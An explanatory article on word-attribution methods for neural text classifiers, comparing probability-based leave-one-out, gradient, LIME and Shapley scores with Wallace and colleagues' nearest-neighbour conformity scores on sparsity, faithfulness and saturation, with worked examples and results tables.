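# Sparsity and faithfulness of word attributions based on a text classifier's output probability

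## How is a word scored by a classifier's output probability?

A text classifier assigns texts to a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or topics for news stories. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their predictions from many learned numbers that a reader cannot interpret individually. People who want to know why a text got its class therefore use explanations computed after the prediction is made. A common kind is the word attribution, a score for how much each input word contributed to the prediction. Software often displays the scores as a heat map, with stronger colour behind the words that score higher.

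One large family of attribution methods needs little more than the classifier's output probability. These methods remove words from the text, run the classifier again and record how much the probability changes.

### From words to a probability

The network first replaces each word with a list of numbers, its embedding. Layers of arithmetic combine the embeddings into one score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

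p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The classifier gives each class a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's decision, and that probability is its confidence.

Confidence in this sense may not match the chance that the classifier is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that if confidence were a true probability, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 would be correct. They found that modern networks often miss this standard. On one image benchmark, a 110-layer network's average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. So when a classifier's confidence is 0.92, the chance that it is right may well be lower.

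With two classes, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z₁) gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))), so p depends only on the difference between the two logits. That difference equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, where the decision changes. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they can keep rising as evidence accumulates, while the probability only gets closer to 1.

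In an invented example, a classifier scores the review "Charming, warm, slightly slow film" by adding up a fixed contribution from each word on the log-odds scale: +2.0 for "Charming", +1.5 for "warm", −0.3 for "slightly", −0.9 for "slow" and +0.2 for "film". The total is 2.5, so the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)) = 0.924. The example uses addition so that a reader can check every number by hand, although real networks do not combine words this simply.

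### Taking out one word

The most direct attribution method is leave-one-out. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, define the score of word i as the fall in confidence when that word alone disappears:

g(i) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i).

Here x is the text and y is the class that the classifier predicts for the full text; y stays fixed even if the classifier would predict another class for the shortened text. Scoring a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier. A word's score is positive if the word supported the prediction and negative if it counted against the prediction.

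In the example, deleting "Charming" leaves log-odds of 0.5 and a probability of 0.622, so the word scores 0.924 − 0.622 = 0.302. Before colouring the heat map, Wallace and colleagues calculate each word's normalised importance by dividing its score by the total for the sentence. Since some scores are negative, the total used in the table is the sum of their absolute values.

| Word (invented example) | Contribution to log-odds | Probability without the word | Leave-one-out score | Share of total absolute change |
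|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming | +2.0 | 0.622 | 0.302 | 53% |
| warm | +1.5 | 0.731 | 0.193 | 34% |
| slightly | −0.3 | 0.943 | −0.019 | 3% |
| slow | −0.9 | 0.968 | −0.044 | 8% |
| film | +0.2 | 0.909 | 0.015 | 3% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Every word, including "film", gets a nonzero score, although the lowest probability in the table, 0.622, is still well above one half.

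Wallace and colleagues credit leave-one-out to earlier work, but the earlier scores were not drops in probability. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film-review sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Human annotators had assigned that label, so it may not be the class the model predicts. To get the relative change, they divided by the log-likelihood of the full text, which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of that label, so the scores can become very large. The word "masterpiece" averaged 104 in one of their networks and 3.3 in another. In the invented example, deleting "Charming" raises the negative log-likelihood of "positive" from 0.079 to 0.474, a relative change of about 5.

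Li and colleagues also used strongly negative scores to find words that had misled the model. They could do this because they tracked the correct label. For example, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in a very positive sentence about "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". A score based on the drop in confidence in the predicted class cannot be read this way, since that class may be wrong.

The plain probability version is still in use. *AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, applies it to the top class of a classifier of written narratives. It takes a score near zero to mean that the prediction did not depend on that word. This slightly overstates what the score shows, which is that removing the word while keeping all the others barely changes the probability. If two words give the classifier the same information, both can score low even when the prediction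 depends on that information.

Researchers have also applied the method to language models, treating the possible next words as the classes. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) deletes one earlier word from the context and measures how much the next-word probabilities shift. It counts the deleted word as a "pivot word" only if the shift is large, the most probable next word changes, and the word the model actually produced was the most probable either before or after the deletion. A large shift alone isn't enough because it may be among words unrelated to the one the model produced.

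Running the classifier once per word is slow for long texts. A faster method uses the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes when the input changes slightly. A network can compute the gradient for all words in one backward pass. The score for a word with embedding v is the dot product of v with the gradient of the probability p with respect to v. Wallace and colleagues present this score as the first-order Taylor approximation of leave-one-out, because it estimates the effect of removing a word by treating p as a linear function of that word's embedding.

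The gradient score closely estimates the drop in probability from deleting a word when the word's contribution is small, but it can be far off when the contribution is large. In the example, the probability curve has slope p(1 − p) = 0.924 × 0.076 = 0.070 at the full text, so each word's gradient score is 0.070 times its contribution. "Film" scores 0.014, close to its true drop of 0.015. "Charming" scores 0.140, less than half its true drop of 0.302, and "slow" scores −0.063, compared with a true drop of −0.044. The gradient score assumes a constant slope, but the curve flattens near 0 and 1 (saturation), so the slope can change substantially when an important word is deleted.

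### Taking out many words at once

Leave-one-out deletes only one word at a time. Two widely used methods delete various combinations of words and fit a regression to the resulting probabilities.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME gives each distinct word of the text a switch, 1 for present and 0 for absent. It deletes a random number of randomly chosen words and runs the classifier on the rest, repeating this 5,000 times for one prediction in the paper's timing example. Each partly deleted text receives a weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off, so texts closer to the original count more. LIME then selects K words and fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from their switches. Each selected word's score is its coefficient,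 and all other words score zero. Whoever runs LIME chooses K, so a short explanation is not evidence that the classifier relied on few words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the sampling as a source of uncertainty, since a new set of random deletions can produce different scores for the same prediction.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's regression but replaced its heuristic weights. They required that the scores plus a base value add up to the classifier's output, that an absent word score zero, and that a word's score not fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present. They showed that only the Shapley values of cooperative game theory meet all three requirements. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that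 word is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time to an empty text. Their method, KernelSHAP, obtains these values by regression. It gives a text that keeps s of M words the weight (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s)), where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of M. For a five-word text, the weight is 0.2 when one or four words remain and 0.067 when two or three do. The empty and full texts have infinite weight, so the regression must match the classifier's output on them exactly. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of them.

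The invented review has five words and so only 32 subsets, which means its Shapley values can be computed without sampling. If absent words are deleted, the values are 0.330 for "Charming", 0.244 for "warm", −0.046 for "slightly", −0.136 for "slow" and 0.031 for "film". Before rounding, they add up to 0.424, exactly the difference between the probabilities for the full text (0.924) and the empty text (0.5). The leave-one-out scores add up to about 0.45, which doesn't correspond to the difference in probability between any particular pair of texts.

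The word "slow" best shows how the methods differ. Its share of the total absolute score is 8% under leave-one-out, 18% under the gradient and 17% under Shapley values, for the same classifier and text. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that leave-one-out is a single term of the Shapley average, the one in which the word is added to all the others. When "slow" is added last, it lowers the probability by 0.044, compared with 0.211 when it is added first, because "Charming" and "warm" have already pushed the probability up to where the curve is nearly flat.

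Sarpong and Commey define the quantity to explain as the logit, the score before the softmax. On the log-odds scale, all three methods would return the example's five contributions unchanged, so their disagreement here comes entirely from measuring in probabilities. With real networks, methods also disagree for other reasons. The survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey would not call either explanation wrong just because the two disagree, since methods that define "absent" differently measure different things.

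### Faithful and plausible explanations

If methods disagree, people need a standard for choosing between them, and two standards, plausibility and faithfulness, are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A plausible explanation can accompany a wrong prediction and can misdescribe the model.

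An explanation is plausible if it matches a reader's idea of how the task should be done and faithful if it matches how the classifier does it, so it can be faithful without being plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. These words make no sense as reasons for calling a text atheist. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the explanation was probably faithful. A more plausible explanation that highlighted words like "God" would have hidden the classifier's reliance on headers.

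Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite failure, an explanation that reads well but misdescribes the model. They imagine a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning, and the defendant's liberty may depend on that mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, because anyone who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's work does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by learning to trust the nicer-looking heat maps,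 even though the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning.

People can misread even a faithful heat map. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 150 review sentences with randomly assigned colour intensities to 50 crowdworkers and asked how important a given word had been to the model. Although the colours indicated the answer, word length, sentence length and the sentiment of the word, among other things, affected the 7,500 ratings. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

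Any list of word scores is also limited in what it can express. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, the assumption that heat maps can be faithful if the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The invented classifier meets this condition on the log-odds scale, but ordinary language often does not. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "not", which makes "good" negative and "bad" positive, so no single score for "not" is right in every sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, and they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, per task or per region of the input space, rather than as a yes or no.

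Measuring those degrees is hard because the true contributions in a trained network aren't given, as they are in the table. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as measuring how the probability changes when they delete the top-ranked words (comprehensiveness) or keep only those words (sufficiency). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, notes that they rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Their results can vary with the task and the model, and the thesis still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

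## How many words do probability-based methods mark across a test set?

Leave-one-out gave every word of the invented review a nonzero score, even "film". To measure how many words a reader would see highlighted in real text, Wallace and colleagues applied three attribution methods to the test set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. Leave-one-out and the gradient score, which both track the output probability, highlighted more than a quarter of the words. A version of leave-one-out that tracks conformity, a different measure of certainty, highlighted fewer than a fifth.

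The experiment used a BiLSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and a CNN, which applies filters to groups of three to five neighbouring words. Both were common before transformers became standard for text classification, and the counts may be different for a transformer such as BERT.

Wallace and colleagues wanted an alternative to confidence because networks can be highly confident about inputs that contain no information, such as images of noise or meaningless snippets of text. They argued that confidence can stay high when the evidence is gone, so a change in confidence is a poor guide to which words were the evidence.

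### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

The alternative came from image classification. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, wanted to detect inputs that the training data does not support, including images that an attacker has altered to fool the network. Their method leaves training as it is and changes only how the finished network makes predictions:

1. Run every training example through the network and store the output of each hidden layer, which is a list of numbers, together with the example's label.
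2. Run the new input through the same network and record its output at each layer.
3. At each layer, find the k training examples whose stored outputs lie closest to the new input's output. Both Papernot and McDaniel and Wallace and colleagues used k = 75.
4. Pool the neighbours from all layers and count how many carry each label. The class with the most support becomes the prediction.

Papernot and McDaniel add a calibration step. For each candidate class, they count the new input's neighbours that have a different label and compare this number with the same count for held-out labelled examples. The share of held-out examples with at least as many mismatches measures how typical the new input is of that class.

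Wallace and colleagues use the uncalibrated count. For a network with L layers, the conformity of text x with class y is

c(x, y) = (number of neighbours with label y, over all layers) / (k × L).

A conformity of 1 means that all the neighbours at every layer belong to the predicted class. (In one passage Wallace and colleagues describe the stored labels as the network's own predictions for the training examples. These match the labels in the data wherever the network gets its training examples right.)

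Texts vary in length, but the neighbour search needs lists of equal length. Wallace and colleagues therefore used the final state of each recurrent layer for the BiLSTM, and the largest value that each filter produced anywhere in the sentence for the CNN. With k = 75 neighbours per layer, each text has 375 neighbours from the BiLSTM's five layers (three recurrent and two fully connected) and 300 from the CNN's four. They also replaced Papernot and McDaniel's fast approximate search with a slower, more accurate one, and they report that the choice of k made little difference to the results.

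Switching to nearest neighbours barely changes accuracy. On SST, the BiLSTM scored 86.7% with its softmax output and 86.6% with nearest neighbours. Across five single-sentence tasks and both networks, the two methods' accuracies never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel had found differences of at most 0.3 points on three image datasets.

Conformity leave-one-out replaces confidence with conformity, so the score of word i is c(x, y) − c(x without word i, y).

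### The counts on SST

Wallace and colleagues counted a word as highlighted if its normalised importance reached 0.05. At that threshold, a word appeared on their heat maps in light blue if it supported the prediction and light red if it counted against it. The average sentence had 20.23 words.

| Method | Highlighted words per sentence | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5.32 | 26% |
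| Confidence leave-one-out | 5.79 | 29% |
| Conformity leave-one-out | 3.65 | 18% |

The two leave-one-out rows are the most directly comparable, because both methods delete the same words from the same sentences and differ only in the output they measure. Replacing confidence with conformity reduces the number of highlighted words per sentence by 2.14, or 37%. A fixed threshold of 0.05 is easier to reach in a short sentence than in a long one, but this affects all three methods.

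Wallace and colleagues give no measure of spread for these averages and do not state which of the two networks produced them. The heat maps in their paper also make the contrast look larger than it is over the test set. In the three SST sentences they show, both probability-based methods highlight almost half the words, compared with 26% to 29% on average. The sentences are short. One is "Diane Lane shines in unfaithful". In another, which is about "an intelligent fiction" and ends with "cultural clash", both methods highlight "fiction" and "clash", which Wallace and colleagues consider irrelevant to the sentiment.

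### How conformity can give exact zeros

The definition of conformity likely explains the lower count, but this is an inference that Wallace and colleagues don't state explicitly.

The softmax probability depends smoothly on the numbers in the last hidden layer, so deleting almost any word changes it at least a little. Conformity is the fraction of neighbours that belong to the predicted class, so with 375 neighbours it can take only the values 0, 1/375, 2/375 and so on up to 1. A word's score is therefore either exactly zero or at least 1/375 (about 0.0027) in size. It is zero whenever the shortened text has as many neighbours from the predicted class as the full text had, even if all 375 are different training examples.

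Suppose that all 375 neighbours of "Charming, warm, slightly slow film" are positive reviews, and that 330 are still positive when "Charming" is missing, 360 when "warm" is missing, and all 375 when any one of the other three words is missing. "Charming" then scores 45/375 = 0.12, "warm" scores 15/375 = 0.04, and the rest score zero. The normalised importances are 75% and 25%, compared with 53% and 34% under confidence leave-one-out. Confidence also gave "slow" 8%, above the 0.05 threshold, so it highlights three of the five words, while conformity highlights two. The neighbour counts are invented, but conformity rounds off small effects by definition.

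A word can affect the network's computation and still score zero. "Slow" may well have moved the text's representation in every layer, but its score is zero because the text stayed in a region where the nearby training examples have the same labels as before.

Conformity can also saturate, and more completely than the probability does. A text deep inside a region of positive examples has a conformity of 1. If no single-word deletion lowers it, every word scores zero, and the normalised importance is undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

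Wallace and colleagues report that their method has much higher precision than the probability-based methods but slightly lower recall, and they acknowledge that it may give no word significant importance in highly redundant texts. Their example is a positive review that expresses its sentiment in four distinct ways. If any one is removed, the other three keep the review close to other positive ones. Confidence leave-one-out does better here because it responds to each deletion.

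A redundant sentence with no highlighted words lowers the average just as a sharply focused heat map does, but it doesn't explain the prediction. Wallace and colleagues don't report how many such sentences there were or how many scores were exactly zero, so the drop from 5.79 to 3.65 may partly reflect missing explanations.

### "Terribly" in positive reviews

The number of words a method highlights does not show whether they are the right ones. Wallace and colleagues had noticed that the probability-based methods seemed to score words by the sentiment they usually carry, regardless of context. In a sentence that called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic", both methods marked "terribly" as evidence against a positive prediction.

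To test whether this pattern was general, they took the positive sentences in the SST validation set that contained "great". They replaced "great" with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive" and put "terribly" in front of the new word, which gave 66 sentences. They then ranked the words of each sentence from most negative to most positive score. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 under the gradient, 1.68 under confidence leave-one-out and 7.9 under conformity leave-one-out. The first two methods therefore usually ranked it as the strongest evidence against the positive prediction.

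Wallace and colleagues consider this a defect of the probability-based maps, which they say disregard what "terribly" means in context. But confidence leave-one-out scores the word within the full sentence. If "terribly" means "very" there and the network still treats it as negative, the error is in the network, and a faithful heat map should show it, which would help anyone debugging the classifier.

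A better argument for conformity is that the effect may be tiny. Wallace and colleagues note that removing words such as "terribly" changes the confidence only slightly, and normalisation can turn a slight change into a visible colour. The ranks can't show how large the effect is because they discard the size of the scores. In a positive sentence, few words may count against the prediction, so even a trivial negative score can come first. The 7.9 is also hard to interpret because, if conformity gives many words a score of exactly zero, the rank of "terribly" depends on how the ranking handles ties, which the paper does not describe.

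### Known shortcuts in SNLI

The other quantitative comparison uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference data (SNLI). Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The people who wrote the hypotheses left patterns in their wording, known as annotation artefacts. For instance, contradictions often contain negations or verbs of inactivity such as "sleeping". Models given only the hypothesis can use these patterns to do considerably better than guessing the most common class.

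Wallace and colleagues took the five strongest artefact words for each class from earlier work. For each word, they found the validation examples of that class that contained it and ranked the words in each example by importance, with rank 1 for the word that most supported the prediction. The class means below are unweighted averages over the five words.

| Class | Artefact words | Mean rank, conformity | Mean rank, confidence | Widest gap (conformity, confidence) |
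|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | 2.96 | 4.33 | animal (2.00, 4.73) |
| Neutral | tall, first, competition, sad, favorite | 1.73 | 3.37 | competition (2.33, 5.56) |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat | 1.70 | 3.29 | no (2.53, 5.74) |

Conformity gave 14 of the 15 words a better average rank than confidence did. The exception was "nobody", which both methods ranked first whenever it appeared in a contradiction. Individual heat maps fit the pattern. For the hypothesis "the pets are sleeping on the grass", conformity put extremely high weight on "sleeping", although the premise was about two dogs in the ocean. When the network wrongly predicted that a man in a blue shirt "is wearing a black shirt", most of the weight fell on "wearing" and little on the colour.

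This is better evidence than the "terribly" test because it looks for a shortcut the network is suspected of using, rather than a reading that people find sensible. Wallace and colleagues conclude that conformity may help to uncover biases a model has learned. But nobody had independently established how heavily this network relied on each artefact. Although a model can exploit "no" when it sees only the hypothesis, a model that sees both sentences may not depend on the word to the same extent.

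The comparison may also be partly circular. An artefact is a word that goes together with a label in the training data, and conformity counts the labels of nearby training examples. If texts containing "sleeping" lie close together in the hidden layers, most of their neighbours will be contradictions, and deleting the word will lower the conformity. This could happen even if the word had less effect on the softmax output. The ranks do not show why "no" came so low, at 5.74, under confidence leave-one-out. The classifier may have relied on it less than the artefact studies would suggest, or other words in the sentence may have made up for its absence.

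### The classifier behind the heat map

Wallace and colleagues hedge their central claim, writing that they "suspect" confidence is oversensitive to unimportant changes in the input. They observed that confidence-based maps highlight words that do not look important to a human reader, which is a finding about plausibility. To show that the extra words were unimportant to the classifier, they would have needed a faithfulness test, and they report none.

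Wallace and colleagues' use of "precision" and "recall" needs the same caution. These terms normally refer to numbers computed against a reference set of correct answers, but they use them to describe what they saw in the heat maps. By precision, they mean that conformity rarely highlights words that clash with human perception of sentiment. Their evaluation was mostly qualitative because there was no standard metric, and it involved no outside readers.

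The two leave-one-out methods also explain different predictors. Confidence leave-one-out explains the network with its softmax output, while conformity leave-one-out explains a nearest-neighbour predictor that uses the network's hidden layers without the softmax. For a deployed softmax classifier, a conformity map shows which words kept the text near training examples of the same class, and those may not be the words that produced the probability.

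The similar accuracies do not remove this gap, since two classifiers can be right equally often on different texts. With two classes and accuracies of 86.7% and 86.6%, they could disagree on up to 26.7% of the sentences. The true figure is probably far lower because both use the same hidden layers, but Wallace and colleagues give no agreement rate. Even when the classifiers agree, they may do so for different reasons, because the softmax output uses only the last hidden layer directly, whereas conformity weights every layer equally.

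The extra highlights from confidence leave-one-out may reflect real but small effects on the softmax classifier, in which case the crowded maps are faithful but hard to read. Or they may reflect changes that have little to do with how the classifier distinguishes the classes, as Wallace and colleagues believe. They tried rescaling the softmax probabilities, but the maps looked much the same. Calibrating conformity with Papernot and McDaniel's method brought no improvement either.

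### Later work on transformers

Researchers later applied nearest neighbours to transformers, but mostly for purposes other than scoring words. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, treats conformity as a measure of how far the training data supports a decision and names a follow-up by Rajani, Krause and colleagues, *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020). Rajani and colleagues worked with BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related transformer, and explained each prediction by showing the user the training examples closest to the new one. They used LIME for heat maps over words, so the follow-up is not a replication.

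Their neighbours revealed shortcuts. When BERT, trained on a small part of SNLI, mistook an entailment for a contradiction, the nearest training examples were mostly contradictions and full of colour words. LIME also gave the colour words high weights. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, had found no neighbours that made sense to a human reader on either SST or SNLI.

Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the neighbours it retrieves, which is closer to a faithfulness test than anything in the 2018 paper. They removed the 10% of training examples retrieved most often as neighbours and retrained BERT from the start. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing the same number of random examples. This supports the idea that neighbours reflect what the model learned from. But the test concerns training examples, so it doesn't show whether a fall in conformity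 identifies the right words.

They also count neighbours differently, using only the last layer and giving closer neighbours a larger vote. A weighted vote would produce fewer exact zeros in leave-one-out. The score is still zero if all the neighbours share a label before and after the deletion, but if the labels are mixed, any shift in the distances changes the score. The sparsity that Wallace and colleagues found may therefore depend on counting all neighbours equally.

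Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, apply conformity-style scores to four transformers, from a two-layer BERT to the 24-layer RoBERTa-large. For each candidate class, they divide the average distance to the nearest training examples of that class by the average distance to the nearest examples of other classes. They also show users neighbours instead of highlighted words, and they describe the result as a check on plausibility and consistency, "not a causal explanation".

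Their results are also relevant to the premise that conformity measures certainty more reliably than the softmax probability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the two-layer BERT labelled 906 of the 1,237 "false" examples as "true", getting only 26.8% of that class right. Yet the neighbour-based score for how clearly the chosen class beat the alternative averaged 0.865 for that class, almost as high as the 0.894 for "true". Vellore and Jha attribute the failure to hidden layers that represent both classes too similarly. When that happens, a score based on neighbours repeats the network's mistake. Vellore and Jha often got their best results from early or middle layers, while Rajani and colleagues did best with the last one, so a conformity map for a transformer would depend on which layers its designer included.

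None of this work repeats the SST count with conformity on a transformer. The nearest comparison is for ordinary leave-one-out. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) explained a BERT classifier's decisions on SST and compared the highlighted words with phrases that human annotators had scored as strongly positive or negative. Leave-one-out had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.61, so about half of the words it highlighted lay outside the human phrases. Wallace and colleagues had only estimated precision and recall by eye, and there is still no conformity score for comparison.

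The human phrases covered 37% of the words. Given a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.48, leave-one-out highlighted roughly 47% of the words on BERT (0.37 × 0.61 / 0.48). This estimate is not a replication of the 29% from 2018, because Pham and colleagues measured changes in log-odds, ignored words with negative scores, and chose the threshold that agreed best with the annotators. That threshold was also 0.05, the lowest they tried, but on a different scale. They also found that deleting a single word lowered BERT's accuracy on SST by only 3.5 points, from 87.8%.

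The annotators' phrases covered 37% of words, about twice the share that conformity leave-one-out highlighted on SST and more than confidence leave-one-out did. This is some evidence against the view that fewer highlights are closer to human judgement. However, the 37% includes filler words inside the phrases, so it probably overstates how many words people would pick one at a time.

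## Why does the probability react to so many words, and does rescaling it help?

Wallace and colleagues suspected that confidence was oversensitive to unimportant words. Several causes can make it look that way, and rescaling the probability addresses only one of them, the flattening of the probability curve near 0 and 1.

### Small changes and a relative threshold

Because the softmax output is continuous, deleting almost any word changes the probability slightly. The CNN in the SST experiment keeps only each filter's largest value, so deleting a word has no effect if the word is outside every group of words that produced one of those values and the deletion doesn't create a new group with a larger value. With many filters and about 20 words in a sentence, probably few words meet both conditions.

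Since nearly every word has a nonzero score, the number of highlighted words depends on the threshold. Wallace and colleagues set it at 0.05 of the sentence's total importance. If the total is the sum of the absolute scores, a word's average share in a sentence of n words is 1/n. For the average SST sentence, which has 20.23 words, that is about 0.049. A word in such a sentence therefore needed only slightly more than average importance to be highlighted.

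In a sentence of 20 words or fewer, at least one word must reach 0.05, however little the probability changes. If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, roughly 42% of the words in a 20-word sentence would pass the threshold. Confidence leave-one-out highlighted 29% of words, so its scores were more concentrated than random scores would be. Still, five or six highlighted words in a sentence do not mean that the classifier relied on that many.

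### Saturation

The slope of the probability curve is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. When the probability is near 0 or 1, a large change in evidence therefore changes it only slightly.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) illustrates this with medical triage. The paper audits "System 1" decision models, which are language models adapted to return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In its example, a patient's notes contain two redundant signs of an emergency. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a loss of more than a third, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. If the log-odds started at 1.7, the same loss of 1.7 would lower the probability from 0.846 to 0.5.

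Normalisation hides how small the scores have become. Suppose the classifier in the running example added a fixed 5 to the log-odds of every text. The review "Charming, warm, slightly slow film" would then have log-odds of 7.5 and a probability of 0.9994. Deleting "Charming" would lower the probability by 0.0035 instead of 0.302, but the word's share of the total would rise slightly, from 53% to 58%, and the same three words would still have shares above 0.05. The two heat maps would look nearly identical, although after the shift no single deletion would change the probability by as much as half a percentage point.

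When the log-odds z are large, 1 − p is close to exp(−z), so deleting a word that contributes w lowers the probability by about exp(−z) × (exp(w) − 1). The factor exp(−z) is the same for every word and cancels when the scores become shares. This leaves exp(w) − 1, which exaggerates strong supporting words and never falls below −1 for opposing ones. Saturation therefore concentrates the map on the strongest words in this example.

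Normalisation does more harm when the text is redundant. If several phrases each suffice for the same decision, deleting any one of them changes the probability little, so the accidental effects of the other words make up a larger part of the total.

With two classes, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. This factor is the same for every word, so it cancels when the heat map is normalised, and the map is the same whether it explains the probability or the log-odds. Saturation therefore can't explain why the gradient method highlighted 26% of the words for the SST probability. Most of that highlighting must come from how the network's log-odds depend on the words, together with the low threshold.

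### Texts with a word missing

Deleting a word can also leave a text unlike anything in the training data. Without "slow", the review reads "Charming, warm, slightly film", and a network may respond to the broken phrase as well as to the missing word.

Even a small effect of this kind can change a heat map. Suppose every deletion in the running example lowers the log-odds by an extra 0.1. On the log-odds scale, "film" then scores 0.3 instead of 0.2, and "slightly" scores −0.2 instead of −0.3. Their shares become 6% and 4%, so "film" now passes the 0.05 threshold and "slightly" drops below it, although neither word's own contribution has changed.

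Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study the systematic part of this distortion, known as missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They mask random parts of many inputs and compare how often the classifier predicts each class before and after. When they masked irrelevant parts of brain scans, the predictions shifted towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. They also tested a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on medical exam questions with some words replaced by a placeholder.

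Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its logits. It replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are chosen to make predictions for masked inputs match those for complete inputs as closely as possible. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the input removed, because the bias tends to grow with that fraction.

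MCal reduced the bias more than temperature scaling did. This is unsurprising because the bias measure is based on counts of predicted classes, and temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which leaves every predicted class unchanged. MCal can add a constant to one class's logit to offset a general drift towards another class. Sridhar and colleagues also plot an improvement in LIME and SHAP explanations, but it comes from brain scans, so it is weak evidence about word scores.

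### High confidence in almost empty texts

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model's confidence follows the evidence in a text. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word and rescores the rest, as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They chose the words by gradient score and report that leave-one-out would have chosen the same ones. To find the shortest possible texts, they also followed up to five sequences of deletions at once.

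Their main experiments used three tasks with two-part inputs, and they shortened only one part:

- In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. They shortened the question.
- In SNLI, they shortened the hypothesis and kept the premise.
- In VQA, a model answers a question about an image. They shortened the question.

The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. For example, the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In SNLI, the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "dancing", and the model's confidence in "contradiction" fell from 0.977 to 0.706. Across the full validation sets, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Feng and colleagues report similar results for tasks with a single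 text, including sentiment analysis.

They then gave crowdworkers the same tasks, using 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. One group saw the original texts and another saw the reduced ones. The last column of the table shows results from repeating the experiment after the fine-tuning described below.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Human accuracy, reduced after fine-tuning |
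|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

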